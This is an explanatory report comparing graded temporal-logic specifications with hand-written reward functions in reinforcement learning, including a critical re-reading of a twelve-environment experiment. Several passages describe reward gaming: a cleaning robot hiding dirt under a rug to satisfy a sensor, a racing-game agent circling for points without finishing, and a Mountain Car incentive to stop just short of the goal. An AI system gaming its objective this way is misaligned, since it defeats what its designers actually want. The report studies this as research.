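# Graded temporal specifications and the reward design problem

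## What is a graded temporal specification, and what is it meant to fix?

A graded temporal specification is a logical formula about behaviour over time that scores each behaviour on a scale, often from 0 to 1, instead of only passing or failing it. Computer scientists who check hardware and software against formal requirements developed such formulas, mostly between 2003 and 2014, to express how well a system meets a requirement. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, have since used them to tell the agent what to do. Normally a person does that by writing a reward function, and agents often score well on it without doing the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists around 60 such cases. Supporters of graded formulas think they are harder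 to get wrong than rewards. Critics answer that the formulas contain numbers that somebody has to make up, and that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen number in a formula as easily as in a reward.

### Rewards and proxies

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each move. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier in the run. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. If a run yields rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, its discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected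 return.

The person who writes the reward has a separate problem, called the reward design problem. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on generating rewards with language models, states it in a form that goes back to Lewis and colleagues in 2010. The formulation includes an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function F that scores how well a policy performs the actual task. Running the algorithm with a candidate reward R produces a policy π_R, and the designer's goal is to find the R for which F(π_R) is highest.

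In practice the agent can seldom learn from F itself. Sometimes nobody can write F down, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. Sometimes F is easy to check but almost never satisfied, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack, a case collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The designer then uses a proxy, an objective that the agent optimises in place of what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy as an approximation of a true reward that is too complex to codify exactly. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), designers commonly improve a proxy by trial and error.

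A small experiment shows how a proxy fails. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, put a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy was a sensor's count of the cells that did not look dirty, and the true objective was the number of deliveries to the bin. After 500 training episodes on the proxy, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy but 0 on the true objective, because it had covered two patches of dirt instead of delivering any. Osei also hand-coded a policy that delivered the dirt, which averaged 23.9 on the proxy across 20 random layouts, so the proxy gave the robot no incentive to deliver dirt rather than cover it.

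Many writers describe such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This report uses "Goodhart effect" more narrowly, to mean that optimising a proxy first raises the true objective and then lowers it. Osei's robot does not show this effect, since its true reward stayed near zero throughout training. The distinction matters because the theorems on Goodhart effects concern this rise and fall, and a proxy can be useless without ever raising the true objective.

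### Temporal logic and its true-or-false verdict

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into systems design in 1977, is a formal language for statements about a trace. A trace is one run of the agent, recorded as the sequence of facts true at each step. The basic facts are atomic propositions, and a labelling function decides which of them hold in which state. A run of the cleaning robot with a single patch of dirt might produce this trace:

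| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True at that step | dirty | dirty | carrying | carrying | delivered |

"Next carrying" is true at a step if the robot is carrying dirt one step later, so it is false at step 0 and true at step 1. "Dirty until carrying" requires that "carrying" hold at some step and "dirty" at every step before it, which is the case here. "Eventually delivered" is true because "delivered" holds at step 4. "Always not covered" is true because the rug never appears. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) defines "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p", so only "next" and "until" need separate definitions. A specification can also nest these operators, as in "always, if a cell is dirty, then eventually delivered".

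According to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), interest in LTL-based rewards revived because complex behaviour is difficult to reward directly on an MDP. The usual construction translates the formula into a finite automaton that tracks the run and gives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and 0 otherwise.

That reward gives an untrained robot very little to learn from. The robot moves more or less at random, and random moves seldom add up to finding dirt, picking it up, reaching the bin and emptying the load. Nearly every early run therefore receives 0, including the run that reached the cell next to the bin. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that without a reward signal, the agent cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random until it happens on a nonzero reward. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications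 for Reward Monitoring*, trace this sparsity to the true-or-false semantics itself.

The verdict also does not measure delay. "Eventually delivered" is true whether the delivery happens at step 4 or step 400. An author can add a deadline, say ten steps, but then a delivery at step 1 counts the same as one at step 10, and a delivery at step 11 counts as failure. More deadlines give finer bands, but *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) points out that any such scheme still divides the future into finitely many zones, while the difference between near and far has no natural cut-off.

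### Three ways to grade a trace

A graded semantics gives a formula a number on each trace instead of true or false. Three kinds matter for reward design: one grades delay, one grades the relative importance of a formula's parts, and one grades physical margin.

Discounted LTL grades delay. *Discounting the future in systems theory* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2003) borrowed discounting from economics and game theory, on the ground that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. It also showed that a small change to a system changes the discounted values only a little. *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005) extended the idea to CTL, a temporal logic of branching futures, and evaluated its formulas on MDPs among other models. For LTL, Almagor and colleagues added a version of "until" with a discount function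 η, which starts no higher than 1, decreases at every step and tends to 0. "Eventually p" is then worth η(n) if p first holds at step n. With the common choice η(n) = λⁿ and λ = 0.9, the delivery at step 4 in the trace above is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while a delivery at step 40 would be worth about 0.015.

If the first violation of a discounted "always" comes at step n, the formula's value is 1 − λⁿ. With λ = 0.9, a first violation at step 4 gives 0.34 and one at step 40 gives 0.985, so late violations barely lower the value. An author who wants to rule out violations entirely has to use the ordinary "always", which the logic also includes.

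The discounted return already does something similar, since a single reward of 1 after n steps is worth γⁿ. But the return applies one rate to everything, whereas each discounted operator can have its own rate or none. The return also adds rewards up, while discounted "eventually" takes the value at the best single moment, so a second delivery adds nothing.

LTL with quality functions, written LTL[F], lets an author grade the relative importance of a formula's parts. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced it in *Formalizing and reasoning about quality* (2013) and combined it with the work on discounting in *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2014). A quality function takes values between 0 and 1 and returns another such value. "And" becomes the minimum of its two parts, "or" the maximum, and "not p" becomes one minus the value of p. "Always" takes the minimum over all steps and "eventually"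 the maximum. An author can also multiply a part by a weight or take a weighted average.

Their example is a scheduler that should grant each request at once and keep the grant for two steps. The formula gives weight 3/4 to "grant" and 1/4 to "next grant". Take a trace with one request, at step 0:

- If the grant holds at steps 0 and 1, the average is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1.
- If it holds at step 0 only, the average is 3/4.
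- If it arrives one step late, at step 1, the average is 1/4.

Steps without a request score 1, so the minimum over the whole trace is the value at step 0. Checking a system against LTL[F], or against LTL with exponential discounting, is no harder in complexity terms than checking it against plain LTL. But Almagor and colleagues proved that combining averaging with even one discount function makes some verification problems undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

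Adalat and Belardinelli use a simpler variant of this logic for reinforcement learning. They keep the minimum, the maximum and negation, and take the grades from the atomic propositions. In their pole-balancing task, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at an angle of 0.209. On a trace with angles of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, "always balanced" therefore has the value 0.52, which is the lowest grade "balanced" takes in the trace.

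Signal temporal logic can grade how much disturbance a signal can take before it switches between satisfying and violating a specification. Maler and Nickovic devised the logic in 2004 for continuously varying quantities such as speed or voltage. Its atomic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and its operators can carry time limits. The grade, called robustness, goes back to Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), which used the closely related metric temporal logic. The paper plots two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units", but one obeys it so narrowly that a little noise would make it break the rule.

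Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, give the rules in full. The robustness of "x is below c" is c − x. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum, "always" takes the lowest value over its time window and "eventually" takes the highest. For "φ until ψ", one takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at each moment in the window and φ's lowest robustness up to that moment, then keeps the highest result. Suppose a robot's distance from a wall, at four successive moments, is 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.5 metres. The requirement "always more than 0.2 metres from the wall" has margins of 1.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 1.3, so its robustness is the lowest of these, 0.1. If the required distance were 0.5 metres, the robustness would be −0.2. A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Donzé and colleagues also state that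 if a trace satisfies the formula, so does any other trace that differs from it by less than its robustness at every moment.

Robustness in this form ignores delay inside the window. The score for "Within ten seconds, come close to the dock" depends on the closest approach, whether that happens after two seconds or nine. Partly for this reason, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) introduced a measure of robustness in time alongside the one in space.

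### The case for the formulas, and the relocation objection

Supporters claim three advantages for writing a task this way. First, "until" and "always" express order and prohibition directly, whereas a reward function has to induce them through the size of its rewards. Second, the specification is compositional. Fixed rules compute the value of a formula from the values of its parts, so an author can write and check the clauses one at a time. Third, it is interpretable, meaning that a reader can compare the formula with the requirement in words. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore expect rewards to need less manual engineering and to be easier to maintain. In *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, Almagor and Kupferman (2016) argue against the MDP literature that an MDP is a clean framework for analysis but not a specification language, and that work that begins with a finished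 MDP has skipped the crucial step of obtaining it.

The relocation objection is that graded specifications move the hard choices of reward design into their free constants. A free constant is a number that the stated requirement does not determine and the author must choose, such as the discount rate λ or the weight 3/4. Someone who raises this objection can accept all the claims about order and prohibition and still argue that the graded formula is itself a proxy, and that an agent maximising the formula's value will exploit a poorly chosen constant just as Osei's robot exploited the sensor.

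The inventors of the logics concede part of this. "Quality is a rather subjective issue", Almagor and colleagues write, and the scheduler is an example. Their article gives an immediate grant a weight of 3/4, while the paper by Almagor and Kupferman gives it 2/3 for the same requirement, in nearly the same words. Nothing in the requirement favours either number. The three traces above rank in the same order under both weights, so a scheduler that could pick its trace would behave identically. But when outcomes are uncertain and the scheduler maximises an expected value, the gaps between the traces' values matter as well as their order. Suppose it must choose between a sure one-step grant and a coin toss between the full grant and the late one. At 3/4 the sure grant wins, by 0.75 to 0.625. At 2/3 the two options tie, and at any lower weight the coin toss wins.

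The objection therefore assumes that the requirement leaves a number open and that different defensible values of that number lead to different behaviour. The first assumption is hard to deny. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) call reward design for such formulas "notoriously challenging", and one version of their reward still multiplies the margin in each dimension by a gain that the user sets. The second assumption is an open question in each case, and most of the dispute is about it.

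"Relocate" can also mean three things of very different strength.

A graded temporal specification may contain as many arbitrary choices as the reward function it replaces, in which case the logic only changes the notation. But the choices are hard to count. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, so setting rewards for two goals involves only one real choice, their ratio. A weighted average of two clauses also has one free weight.

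The objection may mean that the formula reduces the number of arbitrary choices but doesn't eliminate them. Under the ordinary "always", one outright violation brings the value to 0, so the author never has to decide how large a penalty would outweigh every possible gain.

Or it may mean that there are as many choices as before, but they are easier to inspect. With λ = 0.9, the value of a delivery halves about every six and a half steps, and a designer can ask the robot's owner whether that sounds right. Few people could answer the same question about a bonus of 40 points. Supporters would probably find this reading the most attractive, but a choice that looks sensible on paper can still produce bad behavior, as it did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course found a lagoon where three of them kept reappearing. It circled there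 indefinitely and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment, since a course without the lagoon would probably not have produced the circling. The same problem applies to a discount rate, because the owner can approve of the half-life without knowing which shortcuts it makes worthwhile.

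## What can a temporal formula say that a simple reward cannot?

The boat-racing agent had a reward that might have worked on another course. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues regard this dependence on the environment as the main weakness of reward functions. They compare specification to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. A program ought to work on all its inputs, but reward functions often need new values when the environment changes. They propose a variant of LTL instead, and argue for it mainly with a two-action example.

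### One price for every bad state

The direct action takes the agent through a bad state for one step, such as a bump against a table, and then to the goal. With probability 1 − p, the careful action leads to the goal without passing through a bad state; otherwise, the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for the direct action and 1 − p for the careful one, so the careful action is better whenever p is below 1.

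Now suppose the designer writes a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor γ of 0.8. Counting from the first move, the two actions are worth:

- direct: γ − r
- careful: (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ)

The term r/(1 − γ) is the sum r + γr + γ²r + …, the total discounted penalty for staying in the bad state forever. Rearranging the terms shows that the careful action wins only if r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) exceeds pγ. At p = 0.1 the factor multiplying r is 0.5, so any r above 0.16 works. At p = 0.19, r must exceed 3.04. The factor is 0 at p = 0.2 and negative at p = 0.3, so no positive penalty works in either case. At p = 0.3, the agent would choose the careful action only if it received a bonus of more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state.

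A discounted return adds up visits to bad states, but the designer only cares whether there are any. The direct action leads to exactly one visit. At p = 0.3, the careful action leads to an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 discounted visits, because an agent that slips never leaves the bad state.

Littman and colleagues' conclusion that no reward function creates the right incentives here holds only for the rewards they consider, with γ fixed at 0.8 and the same penalty for all bad states. With γ = 0.5, any r above 0.375 works at p = 0.3. A designer could also keep γ at 0.8 and reward the agent only for entering the goal from the safe side. But choosing the lower discount factor requires knowing p, and the selective reward requires knowing the layout. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that for some tasks a suitable reward function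 exists in each of several environments, but no single function works in all of them.

### Geometric LTL

In geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed probability μ of expiring at every step. "Eventually p" requires p to hold at some point before the operator expires, and "always p" requires p to hold until it expires. Littman and colleagues added the expiry because agents cannot reliably learn to satisfy plain LTL from finite experience. The value of a formula on a trace is the probability that the trace satisfies it. For a single "eventually" or "always", this gives the same grades as discounted LTL with λ = 1 − μ. If μ = 0.1, a delivery at step 4 counts only if the operator has not expired in the first four steps, which happens with probability 0.9⁴.

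In the two-action example, the formula "no bad state until the goal" always favors the careful action, without any tuning of μ. The direct action leads to the bad state, which makes the formula fail, so its value is 0. The careful action satisfies the formula if the agent avoids the slip and the operator survives two steps, one in the starting state and one in the safe state before the goal. Its value is (1 − p)(1 − μ)², which is positive for every p and μ below 1. The paper's prose names the direct action as the winner, apparently by mistake, since the construction gives that action a value of 0 and an earlier passage gives it no chance of success.

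Littman and colleagues also write several standard benchmark tasks as short formulas. Driving a car up a hill is "eventually at the top", and balancing a pole is "always not fallen". Fetching a passenger and then dropping them off is "eventually (fetched and eventually delivered)". Swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is "eventually always upright".

Swapping the order of the operators in the pendulum formula gives "always eventually upright", which an agent can satisfy by repeatedly swinging through the top. The two formulas differ only on infinite traces. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on finite traces both mean only that the pendulum is upright at the end. The graded logic of Adalat and Belardinelli also uses finite traces, and its minimum and maximum give both formulas the grade of "upright"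 at the last step.

### Memory or logic?

Littman and colleagues attribute GLTL's success in the two-action example to memory. Translating the formula adds one bit to the agent's state to record whether a bad state has occurred, and the reward can depend on that bit. But a designer could add the same bit by hand without using GLTL.

What matters then is how the designer uses the bit. Littman and colleagues describe a penalty for the first encounter with a bad state and none afterwards. Under that rule the direct action is worth γ − r and the careful one (1 − p)γ − pr, so the careful action wins if r exceeds pγ/(1 − p). Some penalty now works for every p below 1, but the size still depends on p, as these values for γ = 0.8 show:

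| Slip probability p | Penalty needed if every step in a bad state costs r | Penalty needed if only the first step does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 |
| 0.3 | no positive value works | above 0.34 |
| 0.9 | no positive value works | above 7.2 |

A better approach is to drop the penalty and reward reaching the goal only if no bad state has occurred. The direct action is then worth 0 and the careful action is worth (1 − p)γ, so the careful action is better for every p below 1, and the designer doesn't have to choose r. The "until" formula produces this rule automatically. The rule requires memory of whether a bad state has occurred, and the logic provides the right way to use that memory. A good designer could find the same rule without the logic, but a one-off penalty is probably more obvious.

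A reward machine generalizes the remembered bit. It is a finite-state device that updates its internal state from the labels of each step and outputs a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says it keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. The agent learns on the product of environment and machine, where each state combines the agent's situation with the machine's internal state. Adalat and Belardinelli prove for their own graded monitors that a policy on such a product needs no further memory to be optimal. Someone still has to set the relative sizes of the rewards, such as 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum in the 2025 paper's example mining task.

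No memoryless reward can express certain tasks, even in a known environment. Abel and colleagues describe an agent with two states and two actions, and a designer who accepts only the policies that use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both of those policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that repeat a single action are optimal too. For a similar reason, no memoryless reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. LTL can express it as "always north, or always east, or always south, or always west", provided the labels record the moves. A reward machine that remembers the first move can also express it. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they found sets with no suitable reward function in nearly every setting they tried.

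The harder comparison is between the logic and reward machines. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Plain LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other cannot. For example, a policy that leaves the safe zone with a tiny probability at every step will leave sooner or later, so it satisfies "always in the safe zone" with probability 0, while a policy that never leaves satisfies it with probability 1. The discounted total from a reward machine changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, so it cannot reproduce this jump. However, plain LTL scores every trace 0 or 1, so in a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order, which a simple reward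 can do.

Grading lets a formula rank outcomes again, since discounted "eventually" gives three different delays three different values. But discounting every operator also removes the jump. Alur and colleagues translate any formula whose operators are all discounted at the same rate into a reward machine that gives every trace the same value. Such a formula therefore can't express anything a reward machine can't, though it spares its author from having to build the machine.

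*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that some plain LTL specifications have no equivalent discounted reward machine if the environment stays as it is. One workaround is to replace the environment with its product with an automaton and adapt the discounting to it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under one further assumption, there are then a reward bound and a discount factor for which the reward-maximising policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues object that methods of this type rely on parameters that depend on the environment's transition probabilities. So although a plain LTL formula has no free constant, translating it into rewards introduces one, and its right value varies with the environment.

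### From formula to machine

GLTL and discounted LTL both build the machine for a formula out of machines for its parts. In GLTL each part becomes a specification MDP, which reads labels and ends in either "accept" or "reject":

1. For an atomic proposition, the machine reads one label and accepts or rejects.
2. For "not", accept and reject change places.
3. For "and", two machines run side by side. The pair accepts once both have accepted and rejects as soon as one has rejected.
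4. For "until", the pair accepts when the right-hand part succeeds and rejects if the left-hand part fails first. Otherwise it continues with probability 1 − μ and rejects with probability μ.
5. The finished machine runs alongside the environment. Accept and reject become final states, and accept pays 1.

Since acceptance is the only source of reward, the policy with the highest expected reward in this product is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Littman and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 coloured cells, where the agent had to avoid blue until it reached red and then reach green. The product had 98 states. In a layout with a partial wall of blue cells between red and green, the optimal policy went round the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because blue was no longer forbidden. They note that with ordinary rewards for red and green, the agent might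 sensibly stop at either.

The reward machines of Alur and colleagues use sums instead of probabilities. For an atomic proposition, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step forever if the proposition holds at the start, and 0 forever if it doesn't, so the discounted sum is 1 or 0. For "not", the machine replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c, which turns a total of v into 1 − v. For "next", it starts one step later, which multiplies the total by λ.

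"Or" takes more work, because the formula's value is the larger of two totals and it isn't clear in advance which will be larger. The machine runs both component machines, tracks the gap between their totals, and outputs whatever reward keeps its own total equal to the larger one. After n steps neither total can grow by more than λⁿ, so once the gap is that large the machine drops the component with the lower total. "Eventually φ" is a long "or": φ now, or at the next step, or at the one after, and so on. The machine starts a new copy of φ's machine at each step and discards copies that can no longer end with the highest total. "Until" adds a similar procedure for minimums. For "eventually delivered", with λ = 0.9 and a delivery at step 4, the machine outputs a reward of 0 at steps 0 to 3 and 0.1 at every step from then on, for a discounted total of 0.9⁴.

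GLTL and discounted LTL agree on single operators but not on combinations. Suppose an agent has two errands, written as "eventually the first and eventually the second", with λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1. Discounted LTL takes the minimum, so the score depends only on the later errand. GLTL multiplies the two probabilities, so the delays add up. Finishing at steps 5 and 6 scores 0.53 in discounted LTL and 0.31 in GLTL. Finishing at steps 1 and 7 scores 0.48 and 0.43. The agent would therefore choose the first schedule under discounted LTL and the second under GLTL, although the formula and the rate are the same. Picking a logic thus involves a choice that the requirement in words may not settle.

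### Where composition breaks down

Even with a single discount rate, the machine can become large. Alur and colleagues consider "always p and eventually not p", which is a contradiction in plain LTL. If the agent can keep p true for k steps and then make it false for good, the discounted value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The best k is 7 when λ = 0.9 and 69 when λ = 0.99, and the agent has to count that many steps.

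With two discount rates, no finite memory may be enough. In Alur and colleagues' proof, an agent waits in a starting state until chance moves it to room 1 after k₀ steps. It then chooses a number of steps k₁ to spend there before moving to room 2 for good. The formula is "eventually always in room 1, and eventually in room 2". The first "eventually" has rate λ₁, and the other two operators have a higher rate λ₂. The value is the smaller of two quantities:

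- λ₁^k₀ × (1 − λ₂^k₁), which rises as the agent stays longer in room 1
- λ₂^(k₀ + k₁), which falls

The best k₁ is close to the point where they meet. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, they meet at about 14 steps for a wait of 10 steps, 23 for a wait of 20, and 56 for a wait of 50. Since the wait has no upper limit, an optimal agent needs an unbounded counter.

This may matter little in practice, because after a wait of 50 steps the whole formula is worth less than 0.00002, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing badly. Alur and colleagues show that a policy with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by ignoring everything after a certain step. If the highest rate is 0.9, two traces that agree for 44 steps differ in value by at most 0.01. At a rate of 0.99, they must agree for 459 steps to guarantee the same bound. However, the method stores the whole history of labels up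 to that point, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. As of 2023, it was an open problem whether any algorithm can compute an exactly optimal policy for several rates, even in a known environment.

Adding averages to discounting causes the undecidability mentioned earlier. Almagor and colleagues prove this with a formula that compares two counts. On a trace with i steps of a followed by j steps of b, a discounted "until" can give formula A the value λⁱ and formula B the value λʲ. The full formula averages A with "not B" and "not A" with B, then joins the two averages with "and". Its value is ½ − |λⁱ − λʲ|/2, which equals ½ exactly when i = j. With λ = 0.9, three a's and four b's give 0.464.

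With this test, a formula can check every step of a two-counter machine, a simple model of computation. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether every possible trace scores above a given threshold would solve this halting problem, so no general tool can certify a threshold for all behaviours. An author who wants to grade both delay and importance, say for a scheduler with weighted grants that should also come soon, needs this combined logic, but can still score a finite run or train an agent on the scores.

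A more basic problem with GLTL is that the meaning of nested operators is unclear, as Alur and colleagues remark. Take "always eventually p" with μ = 0.1 on a trace where p never holds. At each step of the 2017 construction, the inner "eventually" expires with probability 0.1, and if it does, the formula fails. If it survives, the outer "always" expires with probability 0.1, and if it does, the formula succeeds. Each step therefore ends in failure with probability 0.1 and in success with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and otherwise the process continues. This gives the trace a value of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

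*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) later gave nested formulas a precise meaning by treating each expiry as an event in the trace. Under that definition, the same trace scores 0, as it does in plain LTL. Making the operators last longer does not fix the original construction, because its value for this trace rises towards ½ as μ approaches 0. Under that construction, a guard robot told to keep returning to a gate could stay away forever and still score nearly half the maximum.

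## Do agents trained on graded specifications perform better?

The comparisons so far apply to an agent that finds the best policy for its reward. Real agents have to learn a policy, and supporters expect graded formulas to help most during learning, because a run that nearly succeeds gets more reward than one that makes no progress. Adalat and Belardinelli tested this in twelve simulated environments, training agents in each on a true-or-false formula, a graded formula and a hand-written reward, which usually came with the environment.

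### A monitor that pays at every step

Their graded monitor is a finite-state device with registers that store numbers. Each part of the formula has its own register, which holds that part's value on the run so far, computed by the usual rules of minimum, maximum and negation. For instance, the register for "eventually" holds the highest value reached so far.

At each step the monitor updates the registers, multiplies the value of the whole formula by a weight and gives the agent the result as a reward. If a specification contains several weighted formulas, the agent receives the sum. The monitor uses syntax to identify formulas that only prohibit something. Once one of these fails, the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, regardless of the other formulas' values.

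In Mountain Car, for example, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb to a flag. The grade of the proposition "at the flag" rises from 0 at the left end of the track to 1 at the flag, and "eventually at the flag" has a weight of 50. If the grades over four steps are 0.40, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.70, the register holds the highest grade so far, which is 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70, and the monitor gives rewards of 20, 27.5, 27.5 and 35. The true-or-false monitor gives no reward at any of these steps.

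Rewarding the agent at every step also changes its objective from the value of the finished trace to a discounted sum of running values. In Mountain Car, the run and its rewards end when the car reaches the flag. Once the car has come 95 percent of the way, it receives 47.5 for each further step it spends short of the flag, even if it rolls back down, while reaching the flag gives it 50 once. The best plan is therefore to turn back just before the flag and let the time run out, an incentive that the true-or-false monitor does not create.

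### Results in twelve environments

For the six grid worlds, Adalat and Belardinelli used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return of each action in each state, with 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each. For the six continuous environments, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural network in small steps, with ten runs of 500,000 or a million time steps each. They scored each episode by "task completion", a number between 0 and 1 that they computed at the last step and hid from the agent.

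The table gives the average over all training episodes, in percent. In four grid worlds, the "graded" monitor used only true-or-false propositions. Adalat and Belardinelli left out distance to the goal there because it tended to draw agents towards obstacles.

| Environment | Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor | Graded propositions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | swing a two-link arm up to a height | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 | yes |
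| CartPole | balance a pole and reach a position | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 | yes |
| Mountain Car | climb to a flag | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 | yes |
| Pendulum | swing up and hold | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 | yes |
| Frozen Lake | cross a grid with holes | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 | no |
| Cliff Walking | reach a goal beside a cliff | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 | no |
| Taxi | fetch and deliver a passenger | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 | no |
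| Bipedal Walker | walk without falling | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | land softly on a pad | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 | yes |
| Island Navigation | reach a goal, avoid water | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | no |
| Conveyor Belt | save a vase from falling | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 | yes |
| Sokoban | reach a goal, keep a box out of corners | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 | yes |

Agents trained with the graded monitor do better than those trained with the true-or-false monitor in every environment except Frozen Lake. However, the hand-written reward leads to higher scores than the graded monitor in nine of the twelve environments. The graded monitor does clearly better than the hand-written reward only in Mountain Car and Sokoban, and the two tie in Frozen Lake.

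Adalat and Belardinelli summarise the results more favourably, writing that the graded monitor "consistently matches or outperforms" the true-or-false one and sometimes surpasses the hand-written reward. The first claim does not hold in Frozen Lake, and the second holds in two environments. They also report shorter convergence times, but training on the graded monitor never met their convergence test in the six continuous environments. In the two grid worlds with graded propositions, it converged later than training on the true-or-false monitor, after 518 episodes rather than 468 in Conveyor Belt and 103 rather than 71 in Sokoban.

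The Frozen Lake results also suggest that a small lead means little. Both monitors use the same formulas and the same true-or-false propositions there, so they should give the same rewards, yet their scores differ by 3.2 points. The graded monitor's leads over the hand-written reward are smaller, at 2.5 points in Mountain Car and 2.9 in Sokoban.

### What the scores measure

In Mountain Car, task completion is the car's final position on the formula's scale. The car starts near the bottom of the valley, which counts as 40 percent. All three kinds of agent averaged between 37 and 42 percent, so most runs probably ended with the car still in the valley.

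The wide gap in Acrobot is also hard to attribute to grading. The environment's own reward is as sparse as a true-or-false one, since it gives −1 at every step until the tip of the arm reaches the target height. The true-or-false monitor gives the same −1 and adds 10 on arrival, so both rewards favour arriving as soon as possible. Yet agents scored 99 percent with the environment's reward and 5 percent with the monitor's, a difference that sparsity cannot explain. The graded specification also raises the weight of the goal from 10 to 50 and adds a clause that rewards upward speed, which guides agents in how to do the task.

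Among the environments with graded propositions, only CartPole, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker use the same formulas and weights for both monitors. Grading adds 2.4 points in CartPole, 27.1 in Pendulum and 7.0 in Bipedal Walker. The Pendulum gain overstates the benefit of grading, because the true-or-false version of "upright" holds only when the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, which almost never happens in simulation.

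The comparison favours hand-written rewards in some ways and the graded monitor in others. Adalat and Belardinelli restricted their formulas to what the agent observes, while some hand-written rewards use more information. For instance, Bipedal Walker's own reward includes forward progress, although the agent does not observe the robot's position. They also wrote both the formulas and the measure used to compare the agents. In CartPole, Mountain Car, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, they built that measure from the formulas' own propositions, which should favour the graded monitor. The hand-written reward still did better in three of those four environments, although in CartPole they had extended it to cover the target position.

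A metric that repeats the formula also cannot show what the formula leaves out. The walker is supposed to reach the end of a course, but both the formula and the metric cover only its posture and speed. A walker that is upright and moving at the right speed at the last step gets the maximum score, however short a distance it has covered.

Averaging scores over the whole of training favours agents that learn quickly. An agent that scores 0 for the first half of training and 100 for the second averages 50, which is less than one that scores 60 throughout. The table therefore reflects how fast agents learn more than how well they eventually do the task. None of the twelve specifications contains "until", so the experiment also hardly tests the ordering of events, where the case for temporal logic is strongest.

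### An earlier test against tuned rewards

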